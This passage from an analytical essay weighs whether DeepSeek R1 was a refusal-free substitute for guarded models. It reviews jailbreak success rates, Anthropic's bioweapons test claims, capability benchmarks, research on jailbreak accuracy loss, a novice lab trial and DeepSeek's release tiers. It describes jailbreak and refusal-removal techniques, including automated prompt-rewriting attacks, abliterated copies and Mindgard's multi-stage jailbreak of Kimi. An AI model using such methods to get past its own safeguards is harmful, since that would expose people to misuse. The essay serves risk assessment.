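| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against "red lines", strict measures to reduce risk, explicit approval and a test without guardrails; DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages |
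| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek can show, and document internally, a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines |

Inc. Russia also reports that an internal ethics committee must approve L2 models. If DeepSeek cannot show the required margin for an L3 model, it may delay the release, substitute another version or restrict certain capabilities.

According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to publish its weights. The company also plans to test models meant for download with the hosted service's protections switched off, to show what others could do with the files. Under such a rule, the relevant figure for R1 would have been 85.9% unsafe replies under jailbreaks, not 4.3%.

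That commitment corrects the main weakness in how DeepSeek presented R1's safety, but it deals only with the difference between the filtered service and the weights. To estimate how an altered copy would behave, DeepSeek would also have to test a version with its refusals removed, and the published accounts of the policy mention no such test.

The levels depend on what a model can do, not on how often it refuses. This makes sense if determined users can remove refusals anyway, because only the model's capabilities would then limit the harm. Weak safeguards therefore need not prevent publication. On Concordia's findings, V4 Pro 0813 would fall into L1 in every area because stronger open-weight models existed, so DeepSeek could publish it even though its safety scores dropped sharply under attack.

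DeepSeek could defend this rule by arguing that a weaker model adds little to what misusers can already download. But the standard is relative, so the limit for L1 rises whenever any company publishes a stronger model. A model that required close examination one month could qualify for easy release the next, even though its capabilities hadn't changed. If other developers adopted the same rule, only the strongest open-weight model at any time would face the stricter tests.

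*И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that the policy describes its red lines as based mainly on expert opinion and early international discussion. DeepSeek documents the safety margin for an L3 model internally. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell how much danger would lead the company to withhold a model. The policy did not name any model that DeepSeek would keep closed, and the company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, including R1's.

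## Anthropic's claim about a bioweapons test

Anthropic tested DeepSeek on bioweapons, the subject on which a refusal-free model would alarm people most. Outsiders know less about this test than about any of the other early ones. They learned of it from a few sentences by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview. He gave no figures, and most of the figures Anthropic released later are for the May version of R1.

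### What Amodei said

Most of the interview was about competition with China and American export controls on advanced chips. Near the end, the host asked Amodei whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek. He replied that its staff seemed to be talented engineers and should take the risks of AI seriously. He then mentioned Anthropic's national security tests, which examine whether models can generate information about bioweapons that people cannot find on Google or cannot easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, in that "it had absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information".

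He immediately added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," but said that progress was exponential and that models might become dangerous later that year or the next. With that qualification, his complaint was that DeepSeek had left out a safeguard that did not matter much yet but soon might. His earlier remark alone sounds like an accusation that DeepSeek had handed out a working aid to bioterrorism. TMTPost's headline, about DeepSeek's "poor performance" in a bioweapons safety test, reflects only the earlier remark and leaves it unclear whether the model was poor at refusing or poor at biology.

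Amodei was using this criterion eighteen months before R1's release. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) quotes him telling a Senate subcommittee that some steps in making bioweapons involve knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks.

### Refusal or capability

A model could do worst on such a test because it never refused a question, or because it had more rare and dangerous information than the others. Suppose testers ask two of the library's chat models twenty questions about an unpublished detective novel. One model wasn't trained on the manuscript, so it answers all twenty by guessing and gets only two right. The other was trained on it, refuses ten of the questions and gets nine of the remaining ten right. The second model reveals far more of the plot, even though the first refuses none of the questions.

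Amodei's words mainly support the reading that the test showed a failure to refuse. He said he ranked DeepSeek last because its model lacked blocks, and he probably would not have called current models harmless in this respect if one had just produced a usable plan for a weapon. He implied some capability, since a model can generate "this information" only if it has it, but he did not say how much of the model's output was rare or correct.

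Steven Adler, who once led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, understood the claim the same way. In *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025), he wrote that DeepSeek's model had few if any guardrails on sensitive bioweapons tasks but was not yet highly capable at them.

On the refusal reading, the test shows at most that R1 answered questions that guarded models refuse. It doesn't show whether the answers were about as useful as a guarded model's would have been, which a refusal-free substitute would also require. On the capability reading, R1 would have come close to being a real substitute, and a dangerous one, because it would have supplied information that a search engine could not. Amodei evidently did not believe this. Earlier in the interview, he had said of releasing model weights, "If a model is not that powerful, then it's not concerning either way."

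### What he left out

Nobody could have checked the claim from the interview, because Amodei omitted almost everything that another tester would need:

- He did not name the version. "The DeepSeek model" could have been R1 or V3, and Anthropic could have run the weights itself or used DeepSeek's filtered service.
- He did not describe the questions, give their number, or say whether the testers asked them plainly or used jailbreaks.
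- He gave no score. "Absolutely no blocks" suggests zero refusals, but zero refusals in five questions would be compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 52%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Zero in 200 would put the rate below 2%.
- He did not name the comparison models or say whether their safeguards were on.
- He did not say whether anyone with the right expertise had checked the answers for accuracy.

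Amodei was presumably comparing DeepSeek's model with other models as their developers had released them, safeguards included. Anthropic explained in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the report it published with that model in February 2025, that it runs biology tests on a version without safeguards when it has one, because refusals would otherwise hide the model's knowledge. But a version like that would have tied with DeepSeek's model for last place, since it has no blocks either. If Amodei was comparing released versions, the ranking shows how often each model answered and reveals little about its knowledge.

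### What Anthropic published later

The same system card describes a test much like the one Amodei had in mind. Experts wrote its 33 questions about biological weapons. Outside experts grade the answers by hand and compare them with those of novices, people with relevant degrees, and people with doctorates. The card reports biology results only for Claude models.

Anthropic returned to DeepSeek in three documents addressed to the US government. On 6 March, Anthropic (2025) responded to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In June, Jack Clark, the company's co-founder and head of policy, gave a House committee the fullest account in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025). He added written answers in September in *Questions for the Record* (2025).

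| Statement | Version | On refusals | On capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei in ChinaTalk, February | Not specified | "Absolutely no blocks whatsoever" | Today's models not "literally dangerous" |
| Anthropic's filing, March | R1 | Complied with most questions, even with clearly malicious intent | No direct capabilities relevant to national security |
| Clark's testimony, June | R1 and R1-0528 | Both rarely refused; R1-0528 refused 4 of 24 questions | Both about six months behind the US frontier |
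| Clark's written answers, September | R1 and R1-0528 | Both frequently complied; same count for R1-0528 | No materially new national security risk |

In each of these statements, Anthropic reported that R1 would answer and denied that it was especially capable. The statements therefore show which of the two readings is right about as well as Anthropic's own word can. They also make it likely that the model in the interview was R1 and that the testers used plain requests.

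The later wording is milder than Amodei's because complying with "most" questions and "rarely" refusing both imply some refusals. DeepSeek had also done safety training. Amodei's "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" was probably a spoken exaggeration of a very low refusal rate, but this is a guess, because Anthropic gave no refusal count for the January R1 in any of the three documents.

The result for R1-0528 is the only refusal result reported as a number. Anthropic asked the model 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponisation, all of which experts had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused four, or 17%, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. With so few questions, R1-0528's true refusal rate on questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 5% to 37%. The difference from Claude is still probably real. If two models had the same true refusal rate, and their results varied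 independently, chance would produce a gap as wide as 12 against 4 only about 3% of the time.

The Claude models also answered about half of the questions. In a written question to Clark, Representative Haley Stevens took his testimony to mean that American models such as Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark repeated his figures in his reply but did not point out that they contradicted her summary. He had testified that 50% was the expected refusal threshold for such content, without explaining where that threshold came from. If experts considered half the questions acceptable to answer, R1-0528's 20 answers out of 24 overstate its failure, but if all 24 questions deserved a refusal, Claude also did poorly.

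The count for Claude may also leave out its service filter. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a stricter set of protections, including measures specifically meant to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such measures should stop far more than half of a set of expert bioweapons questions, so Anthropic may have tested the models without them. That would make the comparison with R1-0528 a fairer test of training but less informative about what Claude's users would experience.

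Clark reported that the January R1 scored about 17 out of 100 on tests of designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, R1-0528 about 22, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 about 50. The one exception he disclosed was the hardest questions in an evaluation of biological weaponisation, on which R1 outperformed both human experts and the newest Claude models. He did not say whether those Claude models had their safeguards on. If they did, and the graders counted refusals as wrong answers, any refusals would have lowered Claude's score.

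### How far Anthropic's interests discredit the claim

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei had just published an essay calling for tighter export controls in response to DeepSeek's releases. He mentioned in the interview that Anthropic had released something that day to make models much harder to jailbreak, so the contrast with a rival without blocks was convenient for Anthropic. Adler, who took the warning seriously, noted that Anthropic "obviously has some incentive to say this".

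In the interview, however, Amodei based his case for export controls on America's lead in AI rather than on bioweapons. He argued that the number of chips China could obtain would decide whether America kept a lead of up to two years, which it could use partly to make its own systems safe. He brought up the test only afterwards, while advising DeepSeek, and said he would be happy for the company to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Anthropic later tied the two subjects more closely. When Stevens asked how urgent the threat from models like R1 was and what Congress should do, Clark's first recommendation was to keep DeepSeek from getting the infrastructure it needed to surpass American developers.

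Amodei's concession that current models were not dangerous makes him more credible, because someone who only wanted to frighten his audience would have left it out. But the concession was easy to make. "Today's models" included Claude, which Anthropic was selling and which, by the company's later figures, had more knowledge of the subject than R1. He could not easily have called R1's knowledge dangerous without raising the same question about his own product.

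Anthropic also had an advantage because it chose the questions and trains Claude to refuse requests it considers dangerous. Claude should therefore do well on a test that reflects Anthropic's view of danger. DeepSeek's developers had never seen the questions. An honest tester could bias a ranking in this way without noticing.

Other evidence supports a less absolute version of the claim. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 was far more willing than V3 to answer plain requests about weapons and drugs, but gave harmful replies to fewer than half of them. R1 may have answered more of Anthropic's questions because expert-level questions resemble ordinary research, although Anthropic reported that R1 complied even when the malice was clear. OpenAI's warning about DeepSeek adds no support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*, OpenAI's response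 to the White House stressed Chinese state control and the risk to privacy and intellectual property, while Anthropic's focused on biosecurity.

Amodei's forecast has held up fairly well, at least by Anthropic's own assessment. Adler reported that, less than four months after the interview, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use bioweapons. By the time of MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic was treating several Claude models as able to give such help with known chemical or biological weapons. R1 itself did not become more dangerous, because its weights have not changed since January 2025. The forecast matters for any later open-weight model that refuses as rarely as R1 and has much more knowledge.

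### What a checkable claim would look like

Anthropic had good reason to withhold the questions and answers. The questions could point someone trying to make a bioweapon towards the steps that matter, and correct answers would be more dangerous. Clark also said that developers could train their models to do well on questions they had seen. But neither reason applies to the model version, the number of questions, the refusal count or the names of the comparison models. Publishing the refusal count would reveal which model answers such questions, but Amodei had already revealed that.

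A statement that outsiders could assess might be as short as this one, which uses invented figures: "We ran the January R1 weights without a filter on 60 expert-written questions, each asked plainly and with a stated malicious purpose. R1 refused two. Claude refused 35 with its filter off and 58 with it on. Experts who did not know which model had written each answer judged 15 of R1's 58 answers correct and hard to find elsewhere." Readers could then see how often each model refused and how capable R1 was, and could calculate the uncertainty themselves. Claude's refusal rate on equally difficult but harmless biology questions would show whether it had refused everything that sounded technical.

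Companies already publish some of this about their own models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists details disclosed about one set of biology tests, including how the testers drew out the model's answers, what human experts scored, and which numerical measures the testers used.

Readers would still have to trust Anthropic about the questions and the grading, unless someone else saw them. The company could give the full set to a government body such as CAISI or its British counterpart, which would rerun the test on the same version of the model and publish whether it got the same numbers. Anthropic could also publish a cryptographic hash of the question file before testing, to show that it had not swapped any questions. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file does. The government body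 would also need to judge whether the questions were a fair selection, which a hash cannot prove.

Most of the arrangements for checking such a test confidentially existed when Amodei spoke. Anthropic states in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that it keeps some results on biological and similar weapons private but shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Leading AI companies share an unpublished virology test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Claude for nuclear risks and gives even Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance. Clark asked Congress to strengthen CAISI so that it could test foreign models confidentially, and CAISI has since published findings on how readily Chinese models answer sensitive biology questions. MCNAIR would apply outside scrutiny to Anthropic as well, encouraging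 the company to develop new evaluations with third parties and have them carry out independent risk assessments.

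## Whether an answer is useful help

Amodei could say without contradiction that DeepSeek's model had no blocks on bioweapons questions and that current models were not dangerous, because a model may answer every question without providing any uplift. Uplift is only what a model adds to people's other resources, such as search engines, textbooks and other models. If 10% of a group complete a task with the internet alone, and 12% of a similar group do so with the internet and a model, the uplift is two percentage points, or a factor of 1.2.

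### Answers, detail, correctness and success

An answer may be empty, or detailed but invented, and even a correct answer may not lead to success. Suppose a reader wants to win a quiz on a detective novel and asks a chat model how the murderer did it. The model may get every detail right, but the reader might still lose because the quiz covers other chapters. Even if the reader wins, the model has provided uplift only if an online plot summary would not have helped as much.

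Cisco's 100% and CAISI's 94% measure how often a model answered, and CAISI's keyword scores for GLM-5.2 measured only how detailed its answers were. None of these tests involved a person trying to use what a model had written.

A compliance rate counts answers to harmful requests whether or not they are good enough to use. Suppose one model answers 94% of harmful requests and a stricter model answers 8%. Suppose also that 40% of the first model's answers and 60% of the stricter model's are usable, which are invented figures for illustration. The first model then gives usable help on about 38% of requests (0.94 × 0.40), and the stricter model on about 5% (0.08 × 0.60). The first model's lead is almost twelve to one in answers but about eight to one in usable answers. It would disappear only if the usable share of the first model's answers fell to about 5%. A gap in compliance as wide as the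 one CAISI found therefore probably reflects some gap in usable help, but compliance rates do not measure its size.

A dangerous project also takes more than one answer. If a task has ten steps, the model gets each step right 80% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result, the whole task succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8^10). At 90% accuracy per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time, so a modest improvement in accuracy can make a large difference to a long task.

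The user's skill matters for the same reason. Someone who notices and corrects half of the model's mistakes raises the accuracy of each step from 80% to 90%, which triples the chance of finishing. A novice who notices none still has an 11% chance. Real tasks can be more forgiving because people can often test a step and try again, but that helps less if they cannot tell which step failed.

### R1-0528's scores in biology

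Benchmarks with known answers at least measure correctness. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report from Shanghai AI Lab, gives scores for R1-0528 on three biology tests relevant to misuse. WMDP-Biology uses 1,273 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. In ProtocolQA, the model reads about a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong and chooses the right correction from a list. In BioLP-Bench, the model has to find a serious error in a procedure without a list of options.

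| | WMDP-Biology | ProtocolQA | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 60.5% | 79.0% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.3% | 76.9% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 84.4% | 48.1% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.1% | 45.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.1% | 73.2% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 69.4% | 37.0% |
| o4-mini | 87.7% | 64.8% | 45.1% |

Every model in the comparison beat the experts on WMDP-Biology. R1-0528 did so by 26 points, but even a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 73.5%. The expert figure comes from just two people, who worked without reference materials. R1-0528 also scored only about one point higher than Llama-3.1-405B, which people could already download before R1 came out, so someone who had Llama would have gained almost no knowledge of this kind from R1-0528.

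The ProtocolQA result is more worrying. R1-0528 had the highest score of any model tested, within about two points of the experts and far ahead of Llama. But on BioLP-Bench, its score was little more than half that of the experts and less than half that of OpenAI's o4-mini.

The format of the questions may explain much of this contrast, since a model can often eliminate bad options from a list. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions to require short answers. All the models it tested, including R1-0528, scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. A person whose experiment has failed has no list of corrections to choose from, so the short-answer scores are probably a better measure of practical help.

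In the Shanghai evaluation, R1-0528 refused 50.4% of 600 prompts about biological hazards, compared with 56.0% for GPT-4o, 64.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 95.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12.8% for DeepSeek-V3-0324. The testers accessed DeepSeek's models through a provider's interface, so a service filter may have raised R1-0528's refusal rate. Even so, on this set R1-0528 looked much like GPT-4o in both its hazardous knowledge and how often it refused.

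### OpenAI's study of the worst case

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate how much harm a capable attacker could do with them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They trained a copy of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, and then to do as well as possible on biology tasks using a web browser. They trained a separate copy in cyberattacks.

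The team compared the biology copy with R1-0528, two other Chinese open-weight models (Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking), and a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI wanted to know what gpt-oss would add to the models that people could already download. The company rates a model's biology capability "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

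On average, across four tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser. On OpenAI's own tests, the results for R1-0528 depended on the kind of question:

- On long written questions about creating biological threats, the retrained gpt-oss beat the approximate expert score of 20%, and R1-0528's result was statistically indistinguishable from it.
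- On multiple-choice questions about know-how that specialists rarely write down, every model beat 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile. None reached 80%, the score for the experts' most common answers.
- On troubleshooting questions about 52 procedures that are not available online, every model fell short of 36.4%, again the 80th percentile for experts. R1-0528 did significantly worse than gpt-oss.

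R1-0528 was therefore strong at writing knowledgeably about biology but weaker at diagnosing unfamiliar laboratory problems, which is presumably where a novice would need the most help.

Refusals can also hide a model's knowledge. On the long written questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused all of them, but its retrained copy beat the experts. The team had to use jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers from R1-0528, which is further evidence that the model was not refusal-free.

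R1-0528 probably did not give novices meaningful help by OpenAI's standard, since it generally scored below o3. But Wallace and colleagues did not retrain it as they had gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that this led them to underestimate its worst case. It is unclear by how much. Further training might not have raised its scores much, because most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and adding the browser, and R1-0528 had jailbreaks in one test and a browser in another.

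OpenAI also had an interest in making R1-0528 look capable, because the stronger existing open-weight models looked, the less harm its own release would seem to add. This makes the finding that R1-0528 trailed o3 more credible. SecureBio reached the same ranking, although OpenAI notes that the browsing setup used for R1-0528 introduced some uncertainty.

### Whether jailbroken models answer less well

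GLM-5.2's replies often leave out some relevant detail when it is jailbroken, and jailbreaks may also make a model's answers less accurate. A loss of accuracy is hard to measure on dangerous questions because few people can judge the answers, and a tester may have no unrestricted model to compare with.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. They made Llama models refuse mathematics or biology questions with known answers, and reworded arithmetic problems to sound sinister so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked whether the answers were right. The "jailbreak tax" is (*B* − *J*) / *B*, where *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is the accuracy of the answers obtained by a jailbreak. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%.

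Jailbreaks that got past refusals about equally often differed greatly in how much they reduced the accuracy of the answers. One barely reduced it. Attacks in which another language model rewrites the prompt reduced it much more, by up to 92% in mathematics. One of these attacks, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, was the forerunner of Cisco's program. Some of the 50 answers that Cisco obtained from R1 may therefore have been considerably worse than what R1 could produce, although Cisco used a newer program and most of its requests did not call for mathematics.

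More capable models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five biology and science tests. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting, and only 2% under the most effective attack.

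The loss also depended on the task. Across all the models, it averaged 12.0% on WMDP-Biology, which mostly tests recall, and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment where Opus 4.6 carried out a longer task as an agent, the loss from some jailbreaks averaged 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore recall facts almost as well as before but do much worse on a long project.

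Neither team tested R1, but its weak refusals probably reduced the loss of accuracy from jailbreaking. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall further as jailbreaks added more text to the request. R1 users would rarely need an elaborate jailbreak, because a well-known one usually worked and many plain requests needed none.

Removing refusals from a model's weights can leave its capabilities almost intact. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% while preserving its scores on tests such as GPQA. An altered copy of R1 could probably stay about as capable as the original too, at least if made with comparable skill. Quickly made copies might lose more capability.

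### A trial with 153 novices

Only an experiment with people can show whether correct answers lead to success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to language models and the internet and 76 access to the internet alone.

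The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used a model.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is one person, which could easily be due to chance, so it does not mean that the models made people worse at the tasks.

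Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

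Participants' experiences help explain why strong benchmark scores did not lead to more success. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text. People who used the models more did not do better in the cell-growing task.

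Nobody in the trial used R1, so the trial cannot show that R1 gives dangerous help. Participants had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and the researchers blocked other companies' models. If these models gave novices at most a modest advantage, R1 would probably not have given them a much larger one, since R1-0528 generally scored below o3 on the tests in OpenAI's study.

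The trial does not show that R1 is harmless either. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were novices, and a trained biologist who can spot a model's mistakes might gain more. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone attempting misuse would have to obtain.

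The trial also did not compare models that refuse with models that don't. The researchers used models without safety classifiers, a kind of service filter, and gave participants tasks that ordinary biology students might also attempt. Refusals would therefore have mattered little, and the result does not show how much guarded models hinder people who are open about a harmful aim.

### When a capability gap matters

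A model that answers freely but is much weaker than its guarded rivals is a poor substitute for them. In September 2025, NIST reported that the best American model in CAISI's evaluation solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1. That December, CAISI published scores for R1 in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. The benchmarks included CVE-Bench and Cybench, which test hacking skills, and GPQA, which tests science.

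| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| GPQA | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |

GPT-5 solved more than four times as many Cybench tasks as the January R1 but led by only 14 points on GPQA, so R1 was a much worse substitute for an American model in hacking than in answering science questions. Long attacks were especially hard for R1. In a simulated attack in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, it broke into the first machine but stalled when it had to use that access to reach the next network. No other model completed the attack either.

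CAISI later measured the gap in months. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, estimated each model's ability from the tasks it solved and found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate is harder to dismiss as selective because CAISI used some tasks that are not public and committed to its tests before seeing the results.

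On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. But the gap varied widely by test. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on the cyber test against an estimated 32% for V4 Pro, while on GPQA it scored 96% against V4 Pro's 90%.

CAISI's evaluation included no test aimed at bioweapons, and V4 Pro may be less far behind in that area. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces another AI model, V4 Pro tied for third among 13 models on a virology troubleshooting test. It got 52% of the questions exactly right, compared with 21.1% for human experts. But the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a model that beats experts on such questions may still not enable a novice to succeed.

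The capability gap between guarded and open-weight models protects people only while the best guarded model is above the level at which help becomes dangerous and the best open-weight model is below it. Suppose that level is 60 on some scale. If the guarded model is at 50 and the open-weight model at 40, neither can give dangerous help, so the gap makes no difference. At 65 and 55, the gap matters a great deal, because the only model that could help refuses to. At 75 and 65, both can help, and a misuser can use the open-weight one. If open-weight models stayed eight months behind, the gap would protect people for eight months.

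In early 2025, R1 and the American models were probably both still below that level in biology, judging by the companies' own assessments. Amodei said so of current models in general, and OpenAI said so of o3, which was stronger than R1. If they were right, neither R1's weaker refusals nor its lag behind American models had much immediate effect on the risk of harm in that field.

By the time of V4 Pro, the answer was less clear. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as having reached its High level in biology, and GPT-5 came out the following month. If V4 Pro matched GPT-5 in biology as it did on CAISI's overall measure, it may have been close to the level at which OpenAI became cautious. But people might not start to succeed more often at that level. The novices in the trial had Claude Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, and the researchers found no large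 gain. The level at which a model becomes dangerous also depends on the user, since an expert needs less help than a novice.

A developer can't settle the matter by showing that its model adds little to what people already have. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level of capability without any one release making a clear difference.

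## The argument that R1 was a refusal-free substitute, premise by premise

A company that sells guarded models can reason about its competitors' releases much as Wallace and colleagues reasoned about OpenAI's own. If people can already get an equivalent answer elsewhere, refusing to give it prevents little. Applied to R1, the argument has four premises:

1. R1 answered requests that guarded models refused.
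2. Its answers were about as useful as a guarded model's would have been.
3. The people whom refusals would stop could get R1 and run it.
4. Those people would have switched to it.

The conclusion is that refusals on hosted models prevented little. A person refused by a guarded model gets equivalent help only if all four premises hold for that person, so small doubts about each premise add up. Suppose that R1 would have answered 90% of the people whom a guarded model refused, that 60% of those would have got a good enough answer, that 80% of those could have got hold of R1, and that 70% of those would have bothered to use it. Then about 30% of the refused people would get equivalent help (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7), and the refusals would stop the other 70%. If all four shares were 95%, the refusals would stop only about 19%.

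These shares are invented, but they illustrate the difference between two conclusions that people often confuse. The strong conclusion, that refusals on hosted models had become pointless, requires every share to be close to 100%. The weak conclusion, that refusals protected people less than before, requires only that R1 gave some refused people help they could not have got otherwise.

### R1 answered what guarded models refused

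The attack tests, in which Cisco found a 100% success rate and CAISI found 94%, support this premise well for users willing to jailbreak R1. The support is less consistent for users who ask plainly, because R1's answers depended heavily on the subject and the set of requests.

Meta published the weights of Llama-3.1-405B in July 2024, six months before R1 came out, and under attack the model complied with 48 of Cisco's 50 requests. If complying under attack makes a downloadable model a refusal-free substitute, then misusers already had one, and R1 cannot be what made refusals pointless.

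GPT-4o, a hosted model with refusals, complied with 43 of the 50 prompts. Cisco's attack program usually worked on the guarded model too, so someone who had the program had little need for a substitute.

This implication does not follow if a real substitute must answer plain requests, not just comply under attack. But by that standard, the 100% and 94% figures that made R1 notorious are the wrong evidence. R1 was also not always much more compliant than Meta's models on plain requests. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it was clearly less safe than Llama 3.3 on cyberattacks but hardly less safe on the broad AirBench set.

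A defender of the premise could reply that Cisco's score doesn't measure how much work each attack took. In DeepSeek's own test, a single random jailbreak worked far more often on R1 than on GPT-4o or the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B, so R1 probably did save attackers some effort. That matters to someone who types prompts by hand and gives up after two or three failures, but much less to someone who automates the attacks, since Cisco's whole assessment cost less than $50.

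Failed attempts are also riskier on a hosted model. OpenAI can see someone repeatedly trying jailbreaks on GPT-4o and close the account, but nobody sees the same person doing this to a copy of Llama at home. Comparing only the success rates, 96% for a downloaded model and 86% for GPT-4o, therefore understates the downloaded model's advantage to a misuser.

Altered copies further weaken the case for treating R1 as special. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it", meaning a copy altered to stop refusing. If he is right, this premise holds for Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss about as well as for R1. How well DeepSeek trained R1 to refuse would then matter mostly for people who would not look for such a copy.

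Even so, getting past a model's refusals can take more than one step. Mindgard jailbroke Kimi 2.6, a later Chinese open-weight model, by interfering with the standing instructions that govern its replies. According to CBS News, the jailbroken model still withheld some of the most directly harmful material, and it gave more detailed replies only after a further stage in which it wrote instructions for a less restricted assistant. Mindgard called the process simple, but it took a week, and many people who ask a chatbot something dangerous on impulse would not spend that long.

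### Its answers were about as useful

If Llama was already available and nearly as compliant, R1 could only have changed the situation by being more useful. R1-0528 had barely more knowledge of hazardous biology than Llama, but it was far better at choosing the right correction for a failed laboratory procedure. So the strongest argument that R1 mattered is its ability, which got much less attention in early 2025 than its lack of refusals.

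In CAISI's tests, R1 scored much closer to guarded models on science questions than on hacking. The premise is therefore fairly plausible when someone wants a question answered, but weak when they want a long technical job done.

Requiring R1 to match the American models may also be too strict. Someone whom Claude refuses gets nothing from Claude, however capable it is, and would gladly accept a weaker model that answers. If R1 was good enough for that person's task and better than a search engine, its lag behind those models was irrelevant.

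This objection is right, but it does not help the argument much in biology, where probably no model of early 2025 was good enough to be dangerous. In hacking, extra ability remains useful because a stronger model can break into better-defended systems. A capable attacker may therefore prefer working around a strong model's refusals to using a weak model that has none.

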